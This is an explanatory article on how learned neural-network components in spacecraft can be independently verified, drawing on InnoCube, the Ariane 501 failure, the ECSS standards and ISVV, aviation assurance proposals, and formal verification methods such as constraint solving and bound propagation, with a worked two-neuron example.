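# Independent verification of learned AI components in spacecraft

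## Learned components in spacecraft and why others must check them

A learned component is a part of a spacecraft's flight software whose behaviour comes from training on data or in a simulator. It is nearly always a neural network. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) traces neural networks in space back to DEMETER, a French satellite launched in 2004 that used one to process wave measurements. Since autumn 2025, networks have also steered satellites. Several companies usually contribute to a learned component, and each has its own reasons to believe that its part works. In independent verification, a separate body with its own methods, management and funding determines whether the component meets its requirements.

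### What a neural network is and how it learns

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable constants. It takes a list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. In each layer every unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products together with one more constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed curve. For a whole layer this is

h = σ(Wx + b),

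where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights, b the biases and σ the curve. The result h becomes the input to the next layer. Without the curve the whole stack would collapse into one linear formula. With it, a network can imitate very complicated relationships.

InnoCube is a 4.2 kg satellite from the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin. Its neural controller, described by Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) in *LeLaR*, has 39 inputs, three inner layers of 64 neurons each, and three outputs. Fully connected layers of that shape hold about 11,000 weights and biases. This is an ordinary size for a control network, which typically has two to six inner layers of 32 to 512 neurons, according to Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*.

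Small as it is, nobody can read it. InnoCube also carries a conventional controller, which is a single formula: one term pushes against the pointing error, another against the rotation. An engineer can follow that on paper. In the network the equivalent knowledge lies spread over 11,000 constants, and the code that runs them is the same loop of multiplications whatever the network does. For the more complex models, according to ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), inspecting the code makes no sense. (ECSS, the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, writes the standards used in European space projects.)

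Training is the search for good weights. In supervised learning, the trainer has inputs paired with correct answers, called labels. A cost function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce that difference. For example, Lupu's team at Caltech and The Aerospace Corporation labelled the Moon in 40 thermal images and trained a network to find it.

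Reinforcement learning needs no labels. The network acts, usually in a simulator, and a reward function scores the outcome. The algorithm then changes the weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. InnoCube's reward is high when the satellite points within about 1° of its target, modest while the error is shrinking, and negative when the satellite drifts away. The last round of training ran for a billion one-second steps, or about thirty years of simulated flight.

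Running the trained network on new inputs is called inference, and it takes little computing time. InnoCube's microcontroller needs about 38 milliseconds per pass and makes one pass a second. The weights normally stay frozen after training, so the same observation always produces the same command. This helps verifiers because the network they are checking does not change. However, Lupu and colleagues retrained their network on the satellite itself in August and December 2025. Each retraining creates a new network, and evidence gathered about the old one may no longer apply.

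### What the networks do on board

Image processing is the most established use. A satellite can sort or analyse pictures before using scarce radio time to send them. Lupu and colleagues also use image processing to point the satellite. Their network marks which pixels of a thermal image belong to the Moon, and the satellite turns to keep the Moon in the centre of the frame.

Camera-based navigation determines another object's position and orientation from images alone. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026), from Stanford University, describes a network that estimates the motion between successive images of a spacecraft absent from its training data. A Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines uncertain measurements with a model of the motion, turns these estimates into position and orientation. In simulated approaches to such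 spacecraft, the median errors were 3.7° in orientation and 2.2% of the distance. Those tests used rendered images, so the method has not yet been tested with a real camera in orbit.

Fault detection has fewer documented flights. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the analysis of telemetry (readings on a satellite's own health) among the tasks that AI already performs on board. In Lupu and colleagues' table of flown missions, only the entry for OPS-SAT, a European test satellite launched in December 2019, mentions a fault-detection model.

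Attitude control, which means turning a spacecraft and holding it steady, is the newest of the four. InnoCube's network first did this in orbit on 30 October 2025.

### A small neural controller and the companies behind it

Suppose a company wants to fly a controller like InnoCube's on a small satellite. Once a second, its neural network receives the current and previous values of the pointing error, rotation rates, wheel speeds and local magnetic field, along with its own last command. It returns three torques, one for each reaction wheel. A reaction wheel is a motor-driven flywheel that turns the satellite one way by speeding up in the other. A more ambitious version also fires thrusters and docks with another spacecraft. For docking, the controller must handle six directions of motion instead of three, and a mistake could also affect the other spacecraft.

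The company will probably buy or borrow much of this controller. Any learned component has much the same parts, and the two satellites discussed so far show where those parts come from.

| Part | What the vendor supplies | A flown instance |
|---|---|---|
| Data or simulator | Labelled examples, or a program that imitates the satellite and its surroundings | InnoCube: Basilisk, an open-source simulator |
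| Pretrained weights | A network that already learned from other data, as a starting point | Moon tracker: DINO, a published vision network |
| Training | The cost or reward function, the software library and the training run | InnoCube: Stable-Baselines3, an open library that the team modified |
| Compiler | Tools that turn the trained network into code for the flight processor | InnoCube: the team wrote its own program to run the network |
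| Processor | The chip that does the arithmetic | Moon tracker: an NVIDIA Jetson TX2 NX |
| Integration | The links to sensors, actuators and the rest of the flight software | Moon tracker: ROS 2, open-source robotics software |

In the Moon tracker, such a chain reaches back to DINO and ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million photographs of all sorts of objects. Forty images are too few to train a vision network from scratch, so the team first trained a small network to reproduce DINO's internal features on ImageNet-21k, and only then used the Moon images. Because the first stage rewards copying DINO's features, the small network also learns any quirks in them. ECSS lists the free supply of published models as an opportunity of machine learning, and dependence on a shrinking number of library makers as a threat.

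The integration of a network needs to be checked as carefully as the network itself. In early runs the satellite swung back and forth across the Moon, partly because someone had inadvertently set a gain in the control software to 2, which doubled every correction and would have caused the swinging even with a perfect network.

### Verification and validation

Engineers separate two questions about a product. Verification shows that it meets its stated requirements. Validation shows that it does what its users need. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of "validation data", meaning the examples on which they tune a network's settings. That is a different thing.)

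The team trained InnoCube's first network with no limit on how fast the satellite could turn. After launch, but before the first test, the project capped rotation at 20° per second on each axis, because a faster spin would strain the antenna rods, weaken the radio link and reduce solar power. A verifier using the original requirements could therefore have correctly approved a network that the operators could not accept. Djebko and colleagues trained the network further, with a penalty for turning faster than 10° per second.

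The stated requirements for learned components also tend to lack detail, because people often use machine learning for tasks that are hard to specify. Nobody can write down every pattern of pixels that counts as the Moon, for example. The data set or reward function then serves as the specification, so verifiers must examine it as well as the network.

### Why the bar is high

Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, lists the usual assumptions for AI on the ground as plentiful data, access for maintenance, fast communication and frequent human oversight. Much of this is missing in orbit. Li and colleagues point out that nobody can normally repair hardware after launch, so recovery has to happen remotely. Software is easier to fix, and InnoCube can store several networks and switch between them on command. But an upload needs a charged battery and a working radio link, both of which a faulty attitude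 controller puts at risk, and InnoCube's passes over the ground station last at most 12 minutes.

Radiation can also cause failures unrelated to training. A single particle can flip a bit in memory, and that bit may be part of a model weight. *The Final Frontier* (Kothari, Liberis and Lane, 2020) puts radiation-hardened parts at half the speed and many times the price of ordinary ones, which helps explain why small satellites often use commercial chips.

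ECSS notes that real data is also rarely available, either because the mission has not yet launched or because the owner will not share it, and that developers mostly rely on simulation instead. Even the Moon tracker, whose camera was already in orbit, was trained and tested on only those 40 images, eight of which formed the test set.

The consequences of a failure depend on what the network controls. Hobbs and colleagues list loss of the mission, interruption of services such as navigation, and collisions whose debris endangers other satellites. They consider pointing errors more manageable than errors in movement from place to place. A satellite that points the wrong way loses power or contact, while one that thrusts the wrong way can hit something. They also describe a "trust gap", in which operators will not trust a system that has had too little testing and will not give test opportunities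 to a system they do not trust.

### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 launch is the standard example of what goes wrong between suppliers, though it involved no neural network. On 4 June 1996, the launcher veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The European Space Agency and CNES, the French space agency, appointed an inquiry board, which reported its findings in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

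The fault was in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures a launcher's orientation and motion. Its software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine aligned the unit before lift-off and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Running it after lift-off had allowed a quick restart on Ariane 4 if the countdown was held late, but served no purpose on Ariane 5. The routine calculated a value that depended on horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value grew too large and the conversion failed. The unit's computer then shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit, which had identical hardware and software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main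 computer read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The main concern here is how the error survived years of checking. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of failure. They protected four and left three unprotected, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed that the three could never grow too large. For the horizontal value, that was true on Ariane 4. Partners at several contractual levels made this decision jointly and also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The supplier tested the unit rigorously, but against a specification that omitted this trajectory. In simulations of the whole launcher, the project replaced the real units with software models, partly because the units had already qualified on their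 own. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals and a turntable would have exposed the fault.

Arguably, this is a case for better testing and has little to do with independence, since the supplier could have run the missing test itself if anyone had given it the trajectory. External experts also took part in the project's reviews, which missed the problem. The board still recommended bringing in people from outside the project, provided that reviews weighed the substance of the arguments and did not merely confirm that someone had done the checks. While an outsider working from a checklist would have found every item complete, one free to ask whether the agreed specification described the right rocket could have helped.

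Learned components make that question harder to ask. The limit in the Ariane software was visible in the code as a conversion to 16 bits, but a network's limits depend on the range of conditions its trainers simulated. The trainers of InnoCube's network varied the satellite's moments of inertia (its resistance to turning) by up to 15% around the measured values. If another company loaded the same network onto a satellite well outside that range, nothing in the code would show the mismatch.

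### The case for outside checking, and its price

Developers tend to test a system with the same assumptions they used to build it. InnoCube's reaction wheels sometimes failed to respond for up to 20 seconds after the satellite switched them on, and at low speeds a wheel could fail to respond to commands for several seconds. The simulator included neither fault. The controller coped, but if it had not, no number of runs in that simulator would have revealed the problem. An outside checker can inherit such an omission, so a second organisation adds little unless it also uses a different method. Hobbs and colleagues tested a different satellite's neural controller in Basilisk, the same simulator in which InnoCube's network was trained. The models of the two satellites differ, but both would share any flaw in Basilisk's physics code.

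A vendor gets paid when the customer accepts the product, so it has a commercial reason not to volunteer for a test that might delay acceptance. This is an inference from incentives, and Ariane 501 does not support it. The board thought the sheer volume of documentation had unintentionally hidden the fatal assumption from outside reviewers. The motive for secrecy is better documented. ECSS warns that others can reverse-engineer valuable knowledge from a good model, and advises guarding access to it as carefully as access to the raw data. Even an honest vendor therefore has a reason to withhold the weights and data that a checker most needs.

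Assumptions also get lost between parties, as the Ariane 5 trajectory did. In a mild case, InnoCube's trainers assumed that two sets of magnetic coils would cancel the satellite's unwanted magnetism. For safety reasons, the project later dropped the software update this required, so only one set was used. The margin of error in training happened to be wide enough to cover the difference. When several companies are involved, somebody has to compare what each one assumed with what the others delivered, and none of them has that job by default.

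The drawback of independent checking is its cost. A checker needs hardware and people who understand neural networks and spacecraft, and ECSS describes AI as still a highly specialised skill. Before their flight, Hobbs and colleagues ran thousands of simple simulations, but only ten tests on the flight processor and eight that added the attitude control electronics. A second organisation would have to buy or borrow an equivalent test bench to repeat even those eighteen tests.

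The objection is strong for a satellite like InnoCube. Its solar panels keep the battery charged even when it tumbles, experiments lasted at most 15 minutes, and a separate monitor switched the network off if the satellite turned too fast. The worst likely outcome was a lost experiment, so a full outside verification campaign would have added little. The objection is weaker if the same network controls thrusters and approaches somebody else's spacecraft, because the people who would bear the loss had no say in how carefully the vendor tested. European standards grade software by the consequences of its failure, in criticality categories from A, the most severe, to D. The ECSS handbook covers machine learning only in categories B to D.

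## What space standards require and who counts as independent

A verifier of satellite software usually begins with plans, review minutes, test reports, and tables that link each requirement to the code and tests that cover it. These process records show that people did certain work on a certain version of the software. Whether the software behaves well has to be inferred from them, and the inference is only as good as the connection between the work and the behaviour. That connection is fairly close for conventional code, but for a neural network, much of the prescribed work concerns parts of the software that have little influence on what the satellite does.

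Two ECSS standards set most of the rules in Europe, and ECSS revised both on 30 April 2025. *Software* (ECSS-E-ST-40C Rev.1, 2025), usually called E-40, covers how to specify, build, verify and deliver software. *Software product assurance* (ECSS-Q-ST-80C Rev.2, 2025), or Q-80, covers quality control, including the rules for outside checks. The revisions added sections on security but none on machine learning.

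Neither standard is law. A customer adapts them to its project, which ECSS calls tailoring, and puts the result in the contract. In its advice on tailoring E-40, ECSS recommends that every project keep a minimum, which does not include independent verification. The minimum consists of basic software requirements, a review of them, the code, validation against the requirements, and acceptance.

### How software gets its category

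ECSS grades a spacecraft's functions before its software. A function is catastrophic (severity I) if, for example, its failure could kill someone, critical (II) if the failure could end the mission, major (III) if it could seriously degrade the mission, and minor (IV) otherwise. The software's category depends on the function's severity and on whether a compensating provision (a hardware device, a second program or an operator procedure) would contain the failure.

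| Severity of the function | Category with no compensating provision | Category with a compensating provision |
|---|---|---|
| I, catastrophic | A | B |
| II, critical | B | C |
| III, major | C | D |
| IV, minor | D | (no separate rule) |

A program that is the compensating provision gets the category in the middle column, so a backup for a catastrophic function is category A.

If the owner of a small satellite rates loss of pointing as critical, a neural network that alone controls pointing is category B. If the owner adds a conventional program that takes over when the satellite turns too fast, that program is category B and the network drops to C. The same categories apply to a neural network that controls docking with an uncrewed target, if the owner rates a collision as critical. With a crewed target, the network would be category A on its own and B with a backup.

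The rule makes sense for safety because it puts the burden on a program that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. But ECSS requires third-party verification only in categories A and B, so an owner who adds a backup also removes the requirement for anyone outside the project to examine the network, and outsiders then have to check only the backup. If a failure of the network could spread to the backup, such as through shared memory, both programs must take the higher category. To keep the network in the lower one, the owner has to run the two programs on different hardware or isolate them within one computer.

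### What each category requires

Most clauses of the two standards apply to all four categories. These are some of the differences that matter for a learned component:

| Requirement | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation by a third party | yes | yes | no | no |
| Validation by staff who did not design or write the software | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Safety and dependability analysis of the software | yes | yes | yes | no |
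| Report on the verification of the code | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Statement coverage in tests | 100% | 100% | by agreement | by agreement |
| Decision coverage in tests | 100% | 100% | by agreement | by agreement |
| Modified condition and decision coverage | 100% | by agreement | by agreement | by agreement |

Coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Statement coverage counts the statements that ran. Decision coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, so the tests must make each "if" come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage is stricter and also requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

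These coverage numbers are informative for a conventional flight program. Its designers write their choices as branches, such as what to do when the battery runs low or a sensor drops out, so tests that reach every branch have exercised at least once every case the designers thought of. In InnoCube, one pass through the loop of multiplications would run nearly all of the code, so an accurate report could show almost full statement coverage after a single observation and still give a verifier almost no information about how the satellite turns.

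### Three kinds of independence

Q-80 requires "a third party" without defining how separate that party must be. IEEE 1012, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' verification standard, is more precise. It distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, as does NASA's independent verification programme. Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where they can. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation chooses what to examine, how and when, and reports its findings without needing the developer's consent. Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls the verification budget, so the developer cannot end an unwelcome analysis by cutting its funding.

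NASA centrally funds a standing organisation for this work in Fairmont, West Virginia. European projects normally hire a company for each job. E-40 makes the customer responsible for the checker's independence and authority, which covers managerial independence. But a note in Q-80 limits the requirement to projects whose risks justify the cost, and allows the customer to consider a less rigorous arrangement, such as an independent team within the same organisation. The clauses on independent verification do not specify who controls the money or whether the third party needs its own tools and simulator.

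"Customer" can also refer to different organizations, because ECSS applies the customer-supplier relationship at every level of a project. A prime contractor is ESA's supplier and also the customer of the firm that writes the attitude control software. If the prime contractor hires the checker, the checker is independent of the software firm but works for a company that also wants to deliver the satellite on time.

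Q-80 requires each supplier to have a product assurance manager with "unimpeded access to higher management". That person still reports to the project manager. The arrangement lets a worried engineer bypass the project manager, but it falls well short of managerial independence.

Technical independence probably matters most for learned components and is the easiest to lose. A separate company with a protected budget can satisfy every clause above and still test the network in the vendor's simulator.

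### The ISVV handbook

European industry calls its version of this practice independent software verification and validation, or ISVV. ESA's *Independent Software Verification and Validation Handbook* (2023), the web page that distributes the guidance, describes ISVV as work by an organisation separate from the developer that complements the supplier's own checks. For projects that adopt Q-80, new clauses in the 2025 edition require that this outside work add to the supplier's own and not replace any of it.

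The guidance dates from 2006 and was updated in 2008. According to Critical Software's *New ISVV Handbook for Space*, the company and the Danish firm Rovsing later prepared the current handbook for ESA, which released it in December 2022. ECSS had not adopted it as one of its own handbooks by late 2023, but Q-80 now refers to it for guidance.

Independent software verification and validation (ISVV) has three parts. Management covers planning, scope and reporting. In independent verification, the checker reviews the specification, design, code and supplier's tests. In independent validation, the checker tests the software itself. *ISVV for Evolutions in Software Development Methods and Processes* (Silva, 2023) lists what changed in 2022. The main addition is an activity, with eight subtasks, for verifying the requirements baseline, which is the customer's statement of what the software must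 do.

That activity addresses the central problem in the Ariane 501 failure, since a checker who accepted the incomplete specification would have approved the unit. E-40 now requires the customer to verify that the baseline clearly describes the software's operating environment and defines the operational scenario. An outside checker who repeats this step has a reason to ask which rocket the numbers are for. For a neural network, the checker would similarly ask whether the baseline gives the ranges of mass, spin and sensor error that the vendor's training should have covered.

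The 2022 handbook also dropped fixed ISVV levels, which the old guide had used to link each criticality category to a level of scrutiny. The customer and checker now define a scope and a budget, then tailor and prioritize the tasks. *Assuring AI/ML-Enabled Safety-Critical Software in the Space Domain* (Petrucci, 2025) still uses fixed levels, pairing category A with "Level 2", a deep analysis of code and design, and category B with a shallower "Level 1".

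For a learned component, a fixed level could oblige a checker to spend months on the code of a multiplication loop, whereas tailoring allows the customer to move that effort to the training data. But if the scope starts from a budget, the customer may also reduce it to fit, and the checker can no longer cite a fixed level when the customer wants to pay for less.

### Weights as configuration data, reused software and generated code

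Q-80 defines software as instructions and data that run on a processing unit, and gives the configuration data of a neural network as an example. A vendor therefore can't exclude weights from software standards by arguing that they are only data. The remaining question is which rules for data and code apply to the weights, and how well those rules work.

Configuration data are values that a program reads, such as a satellite's mass or a controller's gain. Reviews already covered the specification, design, code and tests, and the 2022 handbook added checks on configuration data. Such a check could have caught the gain of 2 that made Lupu's satellite swing across the Moon, because a control engineer can work out what the gain should be. Nobody can work out what any of the roughly 11,000 constants in InnoCube's network should be. A checker can usefully confirm that the weights file is complete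 and is the right version, but not that each weight is correct.

Pretrained weights fall under separate rules in Q-80, which treats anything developed outside the contract as existing software, including free and open-source products. The supplier must assess the software's requirements documents, design, traceability, tests and known vulnerabilities, and fill any gaps by reverse engineering. If that fails, the supplier can rely on the product's service history and on tests based on its user documentation, provided that the history is relevant to the new environment.

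Little of this carries over to DINO, the published vision network behind the Moon tracker. Reverse engineering can recover the layout of its layers, but not a list of requirements that the weights fulfil. Its long record on ordinary photographs is little evidence of how it will perform on thermal images of the Moon. The project therefore has to rely on tests, which it must design from scratch.

Q-80 requires tests of automatically generated code to achieve the same objectives as tests of handwritten code. If a supplier wants to skip some checks on the generated code because it trusts the tool, the tool must be verified at least as strictly as the code would have been. This works for a compiler that turns a finished network into code for a flight processor, because the compiler can be checked against a definite requirement that its output compute the same function as its input.

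Verifying the training program cannot replace verifying the network, even though the ECSS machine learning handbook describes training as generating source code from a desired behaviour. A training program can be free of errors and still produce a bad network if the reward was badly chosen or the simulator lacked some effect.

### Which checks lose their object

The table goes through the steps of ISVV for two controllers that do the same job, one a formula and the other a network.

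| Step | Conventional controller | Neural controller |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's requirements | Do they describe the right satellite and conditions? | The same question, with more at stake, because the training conditions should follow from the answer |
| Software specification | Is each requirement clear, testable and traceable? | Possible for pointing accuracy or turning rate, but not for a task such as recognising the Moon pixel by pixel |
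| Design | Which unit meets which requirement? | Timing, interfaces and layer sizes remain; no single neuron meets a requirement |
| Code | Does the code do what the design prescribes? | The checker can find overflows and timing faults in the loop, but the pointing law is elsewhere |
| Configuration data | Is each value right? | Only version, format and completeness |
| Unit tests | Does each unit return the expected result? | Possible for the multiplication routine; a neuron has no expected result |
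| Independent validation | Does the whole program behave as required? | The same question, but the critical test cases are harder to find |

The top and bottom rows still apply, but the middle of the process loses most of its value as evidence about behaviour. It is still useful because an overflow in the multiplication loop could lose a satellite just as a badly trained network could, and the checker can find the overflow with ordinary methods.

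Validation also becomes harder than the last row suggests. E-40 requires tests with stress, boundary and singular inputs, meaning those at or near the points where the software's behaviour changes. In a conventional program, a checker can read many of these points from the code, where a threshold appears as a number next to an "if". A network's behaviour can also change abruptly, but these changes result from thousands of weights acting together, so the checker has to search for them.

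E-40 also requires that the final validation tests run on the product as delivered, with no change to code or data. Read literally, this requires new validation each time operators retrain a network in orbit, as Lupu's team did. Where tests are impossible, the standard allows analysis, inspection or design review. Inspection and review are of little use for a set of weights, so the remaining option is analysis, which includes mathematical proof.

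Petrucci similarly finds that ISVV only partly transfers to machine learning. He says a network also needs analysis of the data set for bias and gaps, methods for explaining its outputs, tests with deliberately misleading inputs, and tests of resilience to bits flipped by radiation.

### How much does ISVV find?

ESA presents ISVV as a way to improve quality, reduce costs and lower development risk, but consistent figures to support this are hard to find. The 2022 handbook proposes metrics for projects to collect, and in 2023, some fifteen years after the previous guide, Silva still listed more consistent statistics as future work. The revision drew on almost 1,500 answers from agencies and companies about 86 proposed changes. These answers show a broad range of professional opinion, but they do not measure how many faults outside checkers find that suppliers miss. Critical Software also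 sells this kind of work, so its enthusiasm deserves somewhat less weight.

Even a good count of an outside checker's findings is not enough to estimate what the check adds, because the supplier continues testing in the meantime and would have found some of the same faults soon afterwards. The check adds only the faults that the supplier would never have found, or would have found only after launch. A project could improve the estimate by having both sides test the same version separately and comparing their lists, although the comparison would not reveal faults that both had missed.

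The case for ISVV therefore rests mainly on examples such as Ariane 501 and on reasoning about incentives and shared assumptions. Both support using a checker who questions the requirements and runs different tests rather than one who mostly reads the supplier's documents.

### The machine learning handbook and the planned standard

In its machine learning handbook of November 2024, ECSS states that its software quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms and not learning systems, and that standard requirements alone cannot verify machine learning in critical applications. The handbook gives guidelines for selecting, preparing and validating data, for training and testing, and for placing the network inside a "safety cage", a surrounding mechanism that limits its actions. It also covers failure modes and robustness, including the robustness of a network in closed loop.

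Because the handbook leaves out category A, ECSS offers guidance for a docking network used near a crewed spacecraft only if the network has a category A backup, not if it has sole control. The exclusion is reasonable given the lack of knowledge, and it encourages designers to include a backup, which is safer.

The handbook is also limited by its focus on supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which a network finds patterns in unlabelled data. InnoCube's controller learned by reinforcement in a simulator, without a fixed data set, so guidance on checking a data set's labels and balance does not directly apply to it. A verifier would have to work out equivalent checks for the reward function and the simulator. Because a handbook contains advice and no requirements, each project still sets its own rules.

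A chart of standards from ECSS (2025) lists ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, "Machine learning software engineering, verification and validation", as a new document in production or planned as of October 2025. Unlike the handbook, the standard would contain requirements that a customer could write directly into a contract.

The other effort is an ESA research project with the Polish company KP Labs and Airbus Defence and Space, under a contract numbered for 2025. The partners intend to produce a verification plan, recommendations and a software framework, and see the work as a step towards extending the handbook. They will try the methods on telemetry anomaly detection, camera-based navigation and Earth observation. Camera-based navigation is close to what a docking spacecraft needs, but none of the three applications uses a network to command wheels or thrusters, so the project may do little to advance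 the verification of neural controllers.

### Two proposals for an independent step

Aviation faced the same gap earlier. Engineers often draw a development project as a V, with the left side running down from requirements through design to code and the right side running back up through tests, each matched to the level opposite. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing neural networks for aircraft, turned the V into a W by adding data and training in the middle. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. Developers assemble the data and choose the metrics and candidate networks. They train the networks and evaluate the best one on data they have held back. They then convert it for the aircraft's computer and check that it still performs as well there.

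In one more step, called "independent data and learning verification", the checker establishes whether the developers used the data correctly in all the earlier steps, and whether the data are complete and representative of the conditions in the requirements. For the Moon tracker, the checker would ask whether any of the eight test images influenced the training or the choice of network, and whether forty images cover the phases of the Moon and the camera temperatures that the satellite will encounter.

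For InnoCube, the questions would concern the simulator. A checker who compared the simulated wheels with measurements of the real ones might have discovered before launch that the simulator lacked the real wheels' delays. Code reviews and coverage reports cannot supply this kind of evidence. The comparison still would not verify the network's behaviour, because a network trained on good data can behave badly.

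Petrucci's Aerosafe method, a proposal from the satellite manufacturer Thales Alenia Space, is closer to existing space practice. It builds on AMLAS, a published procedure for arguing that a learned component is safe, and fits its steps into the project reviews that ECSS already prescribes. For categories A and B, it adds Independent Model Verification and Validation. The checker validates the requirements and the integrity of the data, then assesses the model's accuracy and the risks of deploying it. The project may not proceed past certain points until this work is complete. Category A also requires monitoring after deployment and checks against regulations.

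Aerosafe goes further than the ECSS handbook by including category A, for which it prescribes formal verification, redundancy and continuous monitoring. Petrucci acknowledges that flight conditions can drift from the training data, that rare cases can go unnoticed, and that formal verification and detailed simulation take a lot of computing and effort. He presents no mission that has used the method. For category C, Aerosafe prescribes only basic testing and documentation. A network lowered to that category because it has a backup would therefore not undergo the independent step, just as it does not undergo ISVV.

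Both proposals give the checker something better to examine than a multiplication loop, but they are much less specific about the checker. Neither specifies who pays, or whether the checker may build a separate simulator and gather new data. A second team at the vendor could carry out most of the listed tasks, but it might share the first team's blind spots.

### Whether the law requires any of this

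No binding law appears to require an independent assessment of AI on board a spacecraft. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for high-risk uses, but its list of these does not include spacecraft control as such, and the act does not apply to systems built exclusively for military purposes. Even for most of the listed uses, providers may assess their own systems. National space laws require operators to obtain a licence, and the licensing authority can demand technical evidence first, but this review covers the mission as a whole and need not include examining a neural network's internal workings.

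The aviation work does not require spacecraft developers to let an outsider examine a network either. EASA certifies aircraft, and its report with Daedalean carries a disclaimer that it is not binding advice and creates no expectations about future approvals. Any duty to allow such an examination therefore comes from a contract. A company that builds, owns and operates its own satellite has no customer who could impose that duty.

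## Proving properties of a network on its own

A checker can learn little about a network's behaviour from its code, but can try to prove properties of the mathematical function the network computes. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a defined set, including inputs that even a million tests would miss. It also suits outside checkers, because they need the network's weights and a precise requirement but not the vendor's simulator or test reports.

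### The statement to prove

The checker chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that the network f satisfies

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

X is usually a box, with lower and upper limits on each input. For a satellite controller, X could contain all observations in which the satellite rotates about one axis at 10° to 20° per second, and Y could contain all commands that slow this rotation. A verification tool searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in X whose output lies outside Y. It finds one, proves that none exists, or stops without an answer. A tool is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true one.

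*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such properties with ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid another. The inputs are five measurements, such as the distance between the two aircraft, their angles and their speeds. One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The engineers who designed the system could write this property down because every input has a physical meaning.

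Single pixels have no such meaning, so checkers of image networks usually settle for local robustness. For one given input x₀ and two small limits ε and δ, this means:

if x differs from x₀ by at most ε, then f(x) differs from f(x₀) by at most δ.

For a network that sorts its inputs into classes, local robustness at x₀ means that the class stays the same for all inputs near x₀. It does not imply that the network's output at x₀, f(x₀), is correct. For example, a controller that always commands zero torque is perfectly robust, but it can't control the spacecraft.

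### Constraint solving

A network of two neurons is enough to show how the tools work. Let

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2,

where relu(z) is the larger of z and 0, a common choice for the curve in each neuron. The requirement is that f(x) is at most 1.5. It holds, because f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and after that the second neuron cancels any further growth.

Constraint solvers such as Reluplex and its successor Marabou give every intermediate value a name, add the assumption that the requirement fails, and look for a solution:

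z = x − 1, a = relu(x), b = relu(z), y = a − b, y > 1.5.

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the search. Everything except the two relus is linear, and the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, either solves a set of them or shows that it has no solution. The solver therefore leaves out the relus at first and keeps only the range of values that each can produce. Since x is never negative, a always equals x. But b may be anything from 0 to 1, so simplex could return x = 2 and b = 0, which gives y = 2. That is not a real counterexample, because when x = 2, z is 1, so b should also be 1.

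The solver then splits the problem into the relu's two cases. If z is at least 0, b equals z, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. If z is at most 0, b is 0 and x is at most 1, so y equals x, which is at most 1. Both cases contradict y > 1.5, so no counterexample exists and the requirement holds.

Each relu whose input can have either sign may double the number of cases. A relu network with InnoCube's three layers of 64 neurons has 192 relus and could in principle need 2¹⁹² cases, a number with 58 digits. In practice, a solver avoids most of these. Many relus have inputs that cannot change sign within X, like relu(x) above, and a contradiction found after a few splits rules out every case that includes those splits.

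### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Bound propagation works forward from limits on the inputs to limits on the output. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic. In the example, relu(x) lies between 0 and 2 and relu(x − 1) between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the proof fails. The calculation combines the largest value of relu(x) with the smallest value of relu(x − 1), although no single x gives both values.

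The CROWN family of methods keeps track of x. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, summarise how these methods work. They replace each relu with two straight lines, one that never rises above it and one that never falls below it. One valid line below relu(x − 1) is x − 1 itself, which gives

f(x) ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1,

and this proves the requirement. The line 0 is also valid, but gives only f(x) ≤ x, which can reach 2. In general, any line α(x − 1) with a slope α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the resulting limit on f is 2 − α. A slope of 0.5 or more is enough for the proof. For the line above the relu, the tools join its two end points, which here gives x/2 and shows that f is never negative.

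The best slope is obvious with two neurons, but in a large network the choice at one neuron affects the limits on all later ones. A method called α-CROWN therefore tunes all the slopes in small steps, much as training tunes weights.

Even well-chosen lines are inexact, and the errors add up from layer to layer. When the limits are too loose, the tool divides the problem and calculates new limits for each part, which is called branch and bound. If it splits the example at x = 1, the second relu is 0 in the lower half and x − 1 in the upper half. The lines then match the relu exactly, and the limit is 1 in both halves, whichever slope the tool started with.

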